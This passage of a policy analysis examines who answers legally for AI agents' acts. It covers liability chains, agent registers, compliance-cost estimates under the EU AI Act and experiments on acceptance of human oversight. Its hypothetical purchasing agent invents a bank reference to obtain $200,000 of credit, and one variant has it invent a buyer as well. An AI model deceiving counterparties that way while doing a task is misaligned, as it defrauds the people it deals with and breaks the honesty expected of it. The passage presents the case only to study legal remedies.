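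*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports data from the security company Arkose Labs showing that agents gave no verified information about what they were or whom they represented in 97.7% of the agent sessions the company classified as legitimate. This figure overstates the legal problem, since a shop can often trace a customer later through an account, a bank card or a delivery address. Still, only 26% of the 300 business leaders in an earlier Arkose survey were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

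Tracing the agent to its user may not make liability much clearer either. One company may develop the model, a second build it into a product, a third deploy the product, and the user give it instructions. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important liability gaps in this chain, especially for model developers.

Baker McKenzie describes a US case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that was using customers' accounts with their permission. The court nevertheless found the marketplace likely to succeed under computer-access laws, and did not accept, at that stage, that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a site. The court's order to stop the agent is on hold during an appeal. Everyone in the case knew who had developed the agent and for whom it acted, but they still disagreed about who had broken the law.

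Arbel and colleagues also point out that the human behind an agent may be dead, abroad, insolvent or hard to find. An agent whose owner paid for a year's computing in advance could keep placing orders after the owner died. Naming a handler gives victims someone else to approach, but handlers can also resign or die. A handler law would therefore need a rule about who takes over and what happens to the agent in the meantime.

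### Registers and digital identities

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identification for tying every action of an AI system to a human. They compare it to the "Know Your Customer" rules that make banks check who their clients are. The World Economic Forum (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" framework modeled on the same rules.

A handler law that required only a name in a government file could leave a victim unable to prove which agent acted. The file might show that agent 4471 belongs to a bakery in Leeds, but not that agent 4471 sent the message in question. Proving that requires someone to verify the owner's identity and issue the agent a credential that other agents can't copy. The agent then has to present the credential whenever it acts, and the business it deals with has to check it and keep a record.

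Even a perfect scheme establishes only who is behind the agent. Arbel and colleagues likewise describe thin identification as a first step, after which the law may or may not hold that human liable.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register that goes further, with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also gives it a defined legal status, with protections such as limited liability to persuade owners to join. As a backstop, courts could set that protection aside. Full registration, meant for agents that handle money or pose significant risks, also requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the owner doesn't, and a contract, readable by both people and software, that fixes how to resolve disputes.

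The bond makes this more useful to a victim than a list of names, because some money is available even if the owner has none. However, a $50,000 bond does not cover a $200,000 loss, and somebody still has to decide whether the owner is at fault.

Werbach thinks the register could grow without a government mandate, because it would give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and cheaper insurance would attract more owners. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. They seem right about fraudsters, who gain from staying off the register. But the incentives Werbach describes could work for ordinary businesses, particularly if large sellers refused to deal with unregistered agents.

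Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. Its actions would have legal effect only if they carried the company's digital certificate, so a seller who accepted an order without one would have no contract to enforce. The human owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, victims would have to seek compensation from the A-corp's own assets, which might be small unless the law also required it to hold capital, as the Delaware draft does for its AI-run companies.

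Arbel and colleagues want the A-corp mainly for "thick" identification, which separates AI agents from one another by their goals so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. They argue that even careful owners can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, while an agent that needs money and computing power would avoid acts that could lose it either. This is a theory about how future agents would respond to fines, and it doesn't depend on a human handler.

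### A purchasing agent defrauds a supplier

A hypothetical five-person American firm makes garden furniture and buys its timber through an AI agent, which a software company built on a large developer's model. The firm tells the agent to get the longest payment terms it can. Nobody tells it to lie, but the agent sends a supplier a made-up bank reference, and the supplier delivers $200,000 of timber on credit. The furniture firm then loses its main customer and closes with $30,000 in the bank and no other debts.

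**With no handler**, the supplier has a good claim against the firm for the price. Baker McKenzie explains that a US law of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract binds. The firm gave the agent the job of buying timber, so a court would probably attribute the order to the firm. The supplier doesn't need to prove fault, because the firm owes the money under the contract. The supplier knows who the firm is and where the timber went, but it still gets only $30,000.

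To recover the rest, the supplier would have to sue the software company or the developer. A fraud claim would be difficult, because fraud normally requires a person who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. US courts also often restrict negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is financial. In California, neither company could argue that the agent caused the loss on its own, but each could argue that the other should have prevented it.

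**An answerable employee.** Suppose a handler law had made the firm name its office manager, who has $20,000 in savings. The supplier gains a witness who knows what instructions the agent had. That could help a claim against the software company if, for example, the manager had already reported that the agent invented references. But if the manager only faces a fine or a ban, the supplier still collects $30,000. If the manager must also pay damages, the supplier collects at most $50,000, including all of the manager's savings.

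A law that made the furniture firm strictly liable would add nothing, since the firm already owes the full price. A law that made the software company liable alongside its customer, without proof of fault, would let the supplier recover the whole $200,000. The software company would then charge more, or refuse to sell to small firms with little money. If the law required proof of negligence instead, the supplier would have to show what tests a careful software company would have run, and might fail.

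**Compulsory insurance.** If the law required the firm to carry $250,000 of liability cover, the policy could pay out even after the firm had closed. But liability policies often exclude unpaid contract debts and deliberate dishonesty, and the insurer could argue that one of these exclusions applied. The law would have to require cover for false statements by an agent, whether or not software can be "dishonest". It would also have to make the firm liable for those statements, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes.

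| Legal arrangement | Most the supplier recovers |
|---|---|
| No handler | $30,000 |
| Answerable employee who faces only a fine or ban | $30,000 |
| Answerable employee who also pays damages | $50,000 |
| Furniture firm strictly liable | $30,000 |
| Software company liable without proof of fault | $200,000 |
| Compulsory insurance with the usual exclusions | $30,000 |
| Compulsory insurance that covers an agent's false statements | $200,000 |

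The supplier's main difficulty is that the firm is judgment-proof, which naming a person cannot fix. If the agent had invented the buyer as well as the bank reference, and had the timber sent to a rented warehouse, the supplier would collect nothing under most of these arrangements without some way to trace the agent. Even the insurance would be of little use, because the supplier wouldn't know whose policy to claim on.

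### Whether a liable individual protects the company

Some critics fear that a handler law would let a rich company avoid liability by blaming an employee. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that naming one human owner may shift blame from the companies that build and deploy an agent to the nearest employee, who didn't design the system and had little power to stop it. ("Moral crumple zone" is the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position.) The article cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend AI systems' decisions, but the interviews don't show that their employers paid victims any less.

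How much protection the company gets depends on the wording of the law. If a statute made the handler responsible instead of the company, the timber supplier would lose its $30,000 claim against the company and get a $20,000 claim against the office manager. A less obvious risk is that a company liable only for negligence could point to its trained and certified handler as proof of reasonable care, even if it gave that handler 400 decisions to check in one morning.

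Personal duties can instead exist alongside the company's liability, as they already do in US employment. Arbel and colleagues cite the standard summary of US agency law, under which employees remain liable for their own wrongs even when the employer is liable too. The employer can usually avoid liability only if the employee was pursuing some purpose of their own, and even then the victim can argue that the employer was careless in choosing or supervising that person. An office manager who ignored warnings about the purchasing agent would normally be doing the firm's work badly, so the firm would still have to pay.

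British financial regulation combines the two as well. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations for agentic AI remain with both the business and its senior managers. (The before-and-after studies cover the effects of bankers' personal duties.)

A handler law could follow this pattern by stating that appointing a handler is no defence for the company, that the company pays the compensation, and that the handler answers only for their own failures. The supplier would then be no worse off than without the law, and the office manager would have a reason to take warnings seriously. But a company that can choose its own handler may pick someone junior, low-paid and easy to replace. To prevent that, the law would have to place the duty on a person who can restrict the agent or switch it off.

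## What compliance is estimated to cost, in money and in time

Someone senior enough to switch off a profitable agent costs more to employ than a junior who only signs for it. Much of the argument about the cost of AI rules goes back to one forecast, in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced it for the European Commission. They estimated the cost of five requirements that the Commission had outlined in a 2020 policy paper. When they finished in April 2021, no firm had complied with any of the requirements, and the AI Act was more than three years from entering into force.

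### The forecast for an average system

Renda and colleagues listed the tasks that each requirement would create and used German government tables to estimate how long each task takes. They multiplied the hours by an hourly wage of €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector, and added the cost of purchases and extra staff. Most experts at one of their workshops thought €32 was too low for AI specialists.

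The estimate is for an imaginary "AI unit" that costs €170,000 to develop. A system that costs twice as much counts as two units. Meeting all five requirements would cost €29,277 a year per unit, or 17% of the development cost. Human oversight accounts for €7,764 of this, made up of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software and €864 for 27 hours of other staff time.

The study acknowledges that "human oversight" is hard to price because it could mean anything from approving each output to fitting a stop button, but it doesn't price these forms separately. Its estimate rises with the system's development cost, so an agent that cost €17,000 to develop would be assigned only €776 a year for oversight, even if it took more actions than a system costing a hundred times as much.

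The method also counts developers and users together. In the study's example, a developer sells a system to three customers for €50,000 each, and the three sales together make slightly less than one unit. The three customers would have to share a tenth of a data scientist's time, although the final Act requires each deployer to assign its own overseers.

Many firms would do some of this work without a law, so Renda and colleagues cut their estimate of the total for 2025 by 36%, to €18,629 per unit. They ranked industries by how heavily they use data, and assumed that the best prepared could avoid half the cost. They didn't measure what firms were already doing.

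### The larger bill for quality management

A second set of figures from the study is much larger. A company with 100 employees would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set up a quality-management system and get one product through its assessment. A quality-management system is a set of documented procedures for checking a company's own work, which outside auditors then inspect. Setting up the procedures takes €80,000 to €160,000 of the total, and most of the rest goes on audits, information security and product documents. A company that already has such a system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and assess the product. (The column headings in the study's table are the wrong way round.)

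These estimates are based largely on interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, about the cost of complying with EU medical-device rules. Six of the 11 workshop respondents considered the estimates the most realistic.

After the initial cost, compliance is estimated to cost another €71,400 a year, made up of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee. The study labels the second item "oversight", but this employee keeps the procedures and technical documents up to date and doesn't watch an AI system. Renda and colleagues modelled the job on the person responsible for regulatory compliance under the medical-device rules, so the role is closer to that of an answerable person than a supervisor.

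Critics who quote €330,050 as the cost of human oversight are including audits and security systems that a firm could need even if nobody supervised its AI. A law that required only a handler would not impose the other costs in that figure.

### How the cost grows with the number of actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 365 days a year, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. Approving every action takes 83 hours a day, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. A supervisor who checks 2% of the actions needs an hour and 40 minutes a day. An answerable person checks none of them. Even if the firm employs that person full time at €62,400 a year, the cost is less than two cents per action.

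The table applies the study's €32 wage to agents of different sizes.

| Actions a day | Approving every action (euros a year) | Checking 2% (euros a year) | Full-time answerable person (euros a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,700 | 200 | 62,400 |
| 10,000 | 973,000 | 19,500 | 62,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 97 million | 1.9 million | 62,400 |

The cost objection is therefore strongest against requiring a person to approve every action of an agent that takes many actions a day. It is weak against requiring an answerable person at a firm with many transactions, though not at every firm. For an agent that takes 100 actions a day, approving every action costs less than a sixth as much as employing a full-time answerable person. The two cost the same at about 640 actions a day. A small firm could avoid most of the €62,400 cost of a full-time answerable person if the law let the owner or a part-time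 employee take the role.

The study's €7,764 covers a tenth of a data scientist's year, or about 195 hours. That is enough to check 64 of the 10,000 actions a busier agent takes each day. It might be adequate for someone who watches a dashboard and investigates alarms, but not for someone who must approve each action.

Checking a sample is cheap because most actions, and therefore most mistakes, go unchecked. If 1% of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are wrong, it makes 100 mistakes a day. A random 2% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one, so the supervisor would soon learn that something was wrong. But about 98 mistakes a day would still go unchecked, and if the agent makes one disastrous mistake a day, the supervisor has only a 2% chance of seeing it. Choosing the riskiest actions for the sample, such as payments above €5,000, would improve those odds at no extra cost, provided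 the firm can tell in advance which actions are risky.

Approval also takes time. A task with 50 steps, each needing a 30-second check before the next can begin, takes at least 25 minutes longer. If the approver has gone home, the task waits until morning. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation objected to human oversight for this reason, giving high-frequency trading and accident avoidance as examples of work too fast for it.

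Few firms would have to pay for a human approver under the AI Act, because it requires human approval only for biometric identification, where every match needs two checks instead of one.

### Why small firms pay more per employee

Renda and colleagues assume that, for most quality-management costs, half is the same for every firm and half rises with the number of employees. They treat the costs of the annual audit and the full-time compliance employee as entirely fixed. On these assumptions, a 50-person firm with no existing quality-management system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product.

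Under the same formula, a ten-person firm would pay €177,000 to €252,000, or roughly €18,000 to €25,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 per employee in a firm of 100. The compliance employee accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of the ten-person firm's cost. Sharing such an employee would therefore help small firms considerably, and the study allows for outsourcing the job.

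The real gap may be wider, because the study leaves out legal advice, which cost €250 to €1,600 an hour and which small firms more often have to buy from outside. Some businesses interviewed thought they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Renda and colleagues expected the set-up cost to discourage new entrants more than firms that had already paid it, but judged that the effect on small firms' survival would probably be moderate if the rules covered only high-risk systems.

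### The dispute over 31 billion euros

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a policy group critical of the draft Act, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021). Mueller forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%.

The €31 billion figure can be reproduced from the CEPS study's higher forecast of AI investment in the EU, which is about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025. Taking 17.2% of that gives €31.3 billion. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that this calculation applies the full cost to every AI system, although the main duties apply only to high-risk ones, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. CEPS also objected that the calculation makes no allowance for what firms already do. With both corrections, the same investment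 forecast gives €2.4 billion over the five years, or €4.4 billion if the cost of assessing products is included.

CEPS was right about the arithmetic. The 10% high-risk share was uncertain in 2021, and CEPS accepted that other researchers might reasonably choose a different figure, but even 15% would leave the total far below €31 billion. The Center had also counted whole sectors as high-risk, whereas in education, for example, the draft covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. The Center's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business seems to add the highest set-up cost for a quality management system to the first year's upkeep. A firm that already had such a system would not pay the full amount.

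Neither total is a good measure of the effect on innovation, though. The Center's estimate leaves out deterred investment, slower digitisation and the departure of entrepreneurs, according to a summary by the American think tank ITIF. The CEPS study likewise gives no figure for the cost of delayed market entry, which it calls "a major opportunity cost". Human oversight is about a quarter of the 17%, so even if the €31 billion estimate is right, only about €8 billion of it is attributable to handlers. The high-risk duties didn't apply in any of the five years, so nobody can check either forecast against what firms spent.

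### Estimates and spending since 2025

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) stated that there were no reliable calculations of compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It repeated an older estimate that compliance would cost a company that follows standard business procedures at most about €10,000 for a high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

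The closest evidence on actual costs comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, to which the Commission received 44 responses. Just over half of those who answered the question had paid extra to comply with a duty to train staff in using AI, which had applied since February 2025. When asked how much, 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at up to €50,000. The sample is small and self-selected, and the duty concerns general AI literacy, not the supervision of a particular system.

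Industry groups give higher figures. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, writes in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a 50-person company making a high-risk product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year after that. For the €320,000, Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2021 study, and the amount matches the top of the study's range for a 50-person firm with no quality-management system. But the article is about makers of machines and medical devices, many of which already have such a system. For those that do, the study's range was €159,000 to €202,000.

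The article's source for the €600,000 is a 2025 study by the German AI Association. According to the article's notes, the study estimates over €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff and €300,000 for each year's operation. These add up to €600,000, so the "initial" cost seems to include spending that recurs every year. DIGITALEUROPE's estimate for the whole economy, €3.3 billion a year, is the same as the 2021 study's upper forecast for the world in 2025. The 2021 study's figure for the EU was €726 million.

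The article's best evidence is the case of a manufacturer that developed an AI camera, then dropped it after reviewing the Act's requirements. The camera could tell people from the animals that kept setting off a factory's safety barriers at night and stopping production. Bonefeld-Dahl lists technical documentation, data-protection assessments, evidence on bias, security tests, monitoring after launch and possible dealings with regulators, but not a human supervisor. One case from a lobby group can't show how often this happens, but it does show a cost that any estimate based on hours and wages would miss, because a firm that abandons a product spends nothing on compliance.

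### Delays to products and the delay to the law

Waiting for an assessment can cost a firm more than the assessment itself. Renda and colleagues compared AI certification with two national schemes for IT security products. The French scheme takes about three months and the Dutch one up to two. Suppose a product that would earn €50,000 a month has to wait three months. If it will sell for five years whenever it launches, the firm loses little more than the interest on the delayed earnings. AI products are often closer to a second case, in which a rival's better model will make the product obsolete on a fixed date. The firm then loses €150,000, about five times the study's estimate of the yearly cost of meeting all five requirements.

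This delay comes from the outside assessment. A handler duty alone would delay a launch only while the firm hired and trained someone and built the controls that person needed, unless the handler refused to approve the launch. (The before-and-after studies cover measured approval delays for medical devices.)

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the deadline for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. By the 2021 estimate, a firm that puts off human oversight of a stand-alone system for the extra 16 months saves about €10,400.

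The official reason is that the preparations were late. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for complying with the Act, and many member states had not set up the authorities needed to enforce it and oversee assessments. According to the regulation, this made the burden "heavier than expected". The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that standards were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates instead, which are easier for firms to plan around.

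The new dates may still distort decisions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 must comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm could therefore rush out a product in November 2027 and then avoid improving it.

The staff paper lists human oversight as one of the Act's requirements, but not among businesses' main complaints. In the Commission's consultation, companies developing AI complained most about missing standards and guidance, followed by uncertainty over which rules applied to them. A separate panel of small and medium-sized firms named the same two problems most often, while only 12% mentioned a lack of resources. However, *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a 2025 policy brief based on 15 interviews, calls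 the oversight provisions "a recurring concern" and recommends changing them. The two findings are compatible, because a firm that complains about missing standards may be unsure how much supervision is enough.

The projected savings also have little to do with handlers. The Commission expected its whole digital package, which also changes data and cybersecurity rules, to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) reports that €222.75 million of the annual savings depended on ending companies' duty to ensure AI literacy. The final law kept a softer version of that duty, so the saving will probably be smaller. The Delors Centre also criticises the Commission for counting savings but not new costs, such as those for firms that prepared for the original deadline and must now adapt again.

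The Omnibus extends several of the Act's reliefs for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. These firms can use simpler technical documents and a quality-management system suited to their size, and they get lower caps on fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes. The reliefs could reduce the fixed costs that burden small firms most, but they don't exempt a ten-person company from human oversight, and its supervisor needs as long to check an agent's action as a supervisor at a bank does.

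## Experiments on whether a responsible human makes people and managers accept AI

A firm could recover part of a supervisor's wages if customers preferred a supervised service, or if other companies bought its AI more readily because a human was responsible for it. Researchers can test this by describing the same system to different people, with and without a human in charge, and comparing their reactions. Most of the experiments below measure only what people say they would choose. None tests the effect of making a person legally responsible, so they are only indirect evidence about handlers.

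### Algorithm aversion

People often stop using a computer program's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it forecasts better than they do. Psychologists call this "algorithm aversion". Giving a human some control over the program might reduce this aversion.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants had a financial incentive to forecast well. In one task, described in Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, they predicted where a student ranked among other students. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its answers, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when they could make only very limited adjustments.

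So a little control can make people much more willing to accept AI, which is encouraging for anyone who wants handlers to be inexpensive. But the participants had that control themselves. A bank customer who reads that a compliance officer can override the bank's system has no more control than before, and may not feel as reassured. The result supports giving users an "adjust" button at least as well as it supports a law requiring handlers.

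Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and point to the millions who already rely on Google Search or Netflix's recommendations. They also note that companies selling algorithmic advice often present it as the work of humans. Those companies evidently expect advice to sell better when it seems to come from a person, but customers who already like the algorithm have little aversion for a handler to overcome.

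### Patients and their doctors

A human in charge seems most likely to matter in medicine. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people resist care from an AI provider because they worry that it will overlook what is particular about them. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. In the ninth study, this worry no longer made people resist AI when it supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it.

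That is good evidence for an approver, but weak evidence for a supervisor or an answerable person whom the patient never meets. In another of the studies, describing the AI's care as personalised also removed the worry, without adding a human.

The size of the preference depends on how good the AI is. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalyzed the same data and found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred it. The original researchers replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had claimed only that resistance exists when all else is equal, as one consideration among several.

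The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, since both accept that patients weigh a human's involvement against other things, including accuracy. If so, a handler should increase acceptance most when a system is new and its record is unknown, and less once people can see that it outperforms human experts. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that is consistent with this. People still found health advice from human nurses more credible than advice from AI, but the content of the advice often mattered more than its source.

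### How much human involvement is worth

Researchers can measure such trade-offs with a conjoint experiment. Participants see two versions of a product side by side and pick one. A computer sets each version's features at random, so an expensive version is as likely as a cheap one to involve a human. Over thousands of choices, the other features therefore average out. The effect of human involvement is

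effect = P(chosen, with human involvement) − P(chosen, without it)

where P is the share of versions that people picked. If they picked 52% of the versions with human involvement and 48% of those without, the effect is 4 percentage points.

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) used this method with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Everyone compared five pairs of systems for processing work visas. They also compared systems for processing parking permits. Half considered permits over which officials had little discretion, and the other half considered permits that depended on need and caring duties, over which officials had a lot. Every system used AI, which made between 25% and 100% of the decision.

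The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
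| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Human involvement helped a little with visas, but less than a quarter as much as better accuracy and less than half as much as an appeal. For parking, neither result for 75% human involvement is statistically significant at the 5% level. Where officials had much discretion, people liked a 25% human share best, at +4 points, though that result is just as uncertain. Perhaps they feared that officials would show favouritism.

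The effect may be larger than average among the people who most need persuading. Among people who would rather deal with an official than an app, support for a visa system rose from 47% with no human share to 54% with a 75% human share. Keen app users showed no such preference. The difference between the two groups was significant for visas but not for parking.

Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that human involvement makes people more forgiving of a system's other faults, such as poor accuracy or secrecy. They tested 66 combinations of human involvement with another feature. Only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. That result suggests that people mind a £100 parking permit less if humans do most of the deciding. The result for a £50 permit points the same way, so the effect may be real.

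In the first parking task, raising the cost from £10 to £50 lost 10 points, while a 75% human share gained 3. If every extra pound puts people off equally, that human share is worth roughly £12 per permit. This would pay for more than 20 minutes of someone's time at the €32 an hour that Renda and colleagues assumed, so a quick check could be worth its cost. But the true gain could easily be zero, and nobody in the experiment paid anything.

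The descriptions also do not test the effect of a handler, because every version included an official and none named someone to blame. Even in the version where the algorithm makes the whole decision, an administrator "processes the application". Participants may also have interpreted a human making 75% of a decision differently, since it could mean deciding three cases out of four or having most of the influence in every case.

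The result for appeals may be more useful to lawmakers. If applicants assume that a person hears the appeal, a right to appeal gives them a human when they need one and, unlike a human approver, takes up agency staff time only when someone objects.

### Managers who read about regulation

A manager has to decide to offer an AI service before customers can accept or refuse it. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether information about regulation changes that decision in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. An earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the details. The participants were 1,245 US managers at health care, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees.

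A control group read that businesses would need to think about strategy, bias, safety and privacy. Each of the other managers read about one of four kinds of law instead:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
- the plans of their own industry's regulator
- existing law, such as the law on negligence and discrimination
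- California's new privacy act

All of them then said in how many business processes, from none to ten or more, they would adopt AI in the following year.

The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the bill lowered it by 0.55, or about 16%, and most of the fall came from firms with revenue below $10 million. Managers who read about the bill also wanted to spend 3 percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, and less on training staff and buying AI products. The fall supports the critics' prediction that rules will slow adoption and burden small firms most. Managers were responding to a paragraph of text, before anybody had paid for compliance.

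In the same experiment, a reminder of existing law reduced managers' planned adoption at least as much as the new bill did, which is less helpful to critics. Existing law can therefore worry managers even without a handler law, though they may not think about it until reminded. A handler law might ease some of those worries if it made a firm's liability clearer, but the experiment did not test that.

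Information about the industry's own regulator had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that industry-specific rules seem less costly to managers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because managers in transport read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation, which was unlikely to put them off AI.

None of the four texts significantly reduced managers' total planned spending on AI. Across the whole sample, none significantly changed plans for joint research, patents or new products either, though health-care managers planned more patents after reading about the bill and retail managers planned fewer. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the authors' summary for Brookings, nevertheless warns that regulation may slow innovation by lowering adoption. This is possible, but it is an inference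 from the adoption result, and managers' answers to the direct questions about innovation do not support it.

All four texts made managers rate safety as more important, which supporters of handler laws can cite, but a higher rating may not lead to any precautions. When asked who is mainly responsible for ethical problems with a firm's AI, only 38.6% of managers chose managers, while 20.9% chose the vendor and 17.2% the engineers. Reading about regulation generally did not change these answers significantly. A law that names a person would at least settle who is responsible.

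The survey's hypothetical questions limit what it can show about real decisions. Managers spent about seven minutes on it, with no money at stake, and most read about a law's demands but not about any benefits to their customers. A real decision takes months and involves colleagues, suppliers and competitors who may adopt AI anyway. Brookings acknowledges that the results concern intentions, not behaviour. The managers also answered in August 2019, when AI could do far less for a business, so the 16% fall may be a poor guide to what managers would give up now.

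No text mentioned a human handler, either. A manager might fear the bill's disclosure duties but happily appoint a supervisor, or the reverse. A newer experiment also didn't test the effect of a handler. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed 2,000 US and British managers videos about AI's benefits for productivity or its threat to jobs, not regulation.

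### AI agents with job titles

Some companies have done almost the opposite of appointing a human handler by giving an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart, as if it could answer for its own work. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026) that managers hoped this would make employees more willing to accept the technology.

Kropp co-wrote *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Each manager reviewed and signed off five documents containing deliberate errors. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but some managers read that an AI tool had produced them, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

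In the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did matter among the 23% of managers whose companies already put AI agents on their charts. Compared with managers who read "AI tool", those who read "AI employee" assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. They also caught fewer errors. (The experiments on oversight cover how well people catch errors in general.)

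The label didn't help adoption, and the magazine Success reports that the researchers found no evidence that giving AI agents names or places on the org chart improved how people used the tools. The result matters because it concerns agents and because the label seemed likely to work.

The finding about responsibility calls for more caution because it comes from a subgroup of about 290 managers, split between three groups, after the full sample showed no effect. Companies with AI on their charts also tend to be larger and keener on AI, so their managers may react differently for reasons unrelated to the chart.

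If calling an AI an employee makes managers feel less responsible, naming a human who answers for the AI might make that person feel more responsible. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing every agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, but they did not test this, or whether customers would sign up more readily for an agent if a named person, and not just the company, answered for it.

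Advice on AI agents concerns control more than responsibility. Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology*, a webinar summary, recommends agents that check in with their users at important decisions, because full autonomy makes people uncomfortable. It gives no figures for the effect, but the advice is consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings on adjustable forecasts. In both cases the user gains control, which a firm can offer without a law.

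### From trust to use

Supporters often reason that a handler makes people trust an AI system, and that people who trust it use it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* describes computer scientists as building AI that people will trust so that more people adopt it.

The second step can fail in either direction. People may trust a supervised service but not pay extra for it, or distrust a system but use it every day because their employer expects them to. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose company leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee reported stronger intentions to adopt it but less trust in how the company would use it. This is only a correlation, but it shows that trust and intended use don't have to rise together.

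Price strongly affects how much checking people want. According to Success, 98% of managers in the control group of the same experiment asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. A survey that asks people whether they want a human to check an AI's work, without mentioning who pays, is likely to measure demand for free checking. Under a handler law, people would face a cost because firms would pass on at least some of the handlers' wages.

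Even when a handler increases use, the increase may not be good. Trust is warranted when the system and the people around it are as reliable as users think they are. Mertz and colleagues (2025) point out that people with too little trust avoid a useful system and people with too much misuse it. A handler who does very little could lead users who would have avoided a system to misuse it instead.

Suppose a clinic offers an AI advice service to 1,000 patients, and the advice is wrong 4% of the time. With no handler, 500 patients use it and 20 get wrong advice. Half of those 20 are suspicious enough to ask someone else, so 10 come to harm, or 2% of users. The clinic then announces that a doctor supervises the service. Now 600 patients use it and the AI gives 24 of them wrong advice, but because patients feel safer, only a quarter of those who receive wrong advice question it. (These figures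 are invented.)

If the doctor stops three-quarters of the errors, six patients still receive wrong advice and four or five of them, less than 1% of users, come to harm. Both the patients and the clinic are better off. If the doctor is busy and stops only a tenth of the errors, about 16 patients come to harm, or 2.7% of users. The service is more popular than it was without a doctor, but also more dangerous for each user. Both doctors would score the same in an experiment that measured only acceptance, because the patients read the same announcement.

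## Experiments on whether the human in charge prevents errors

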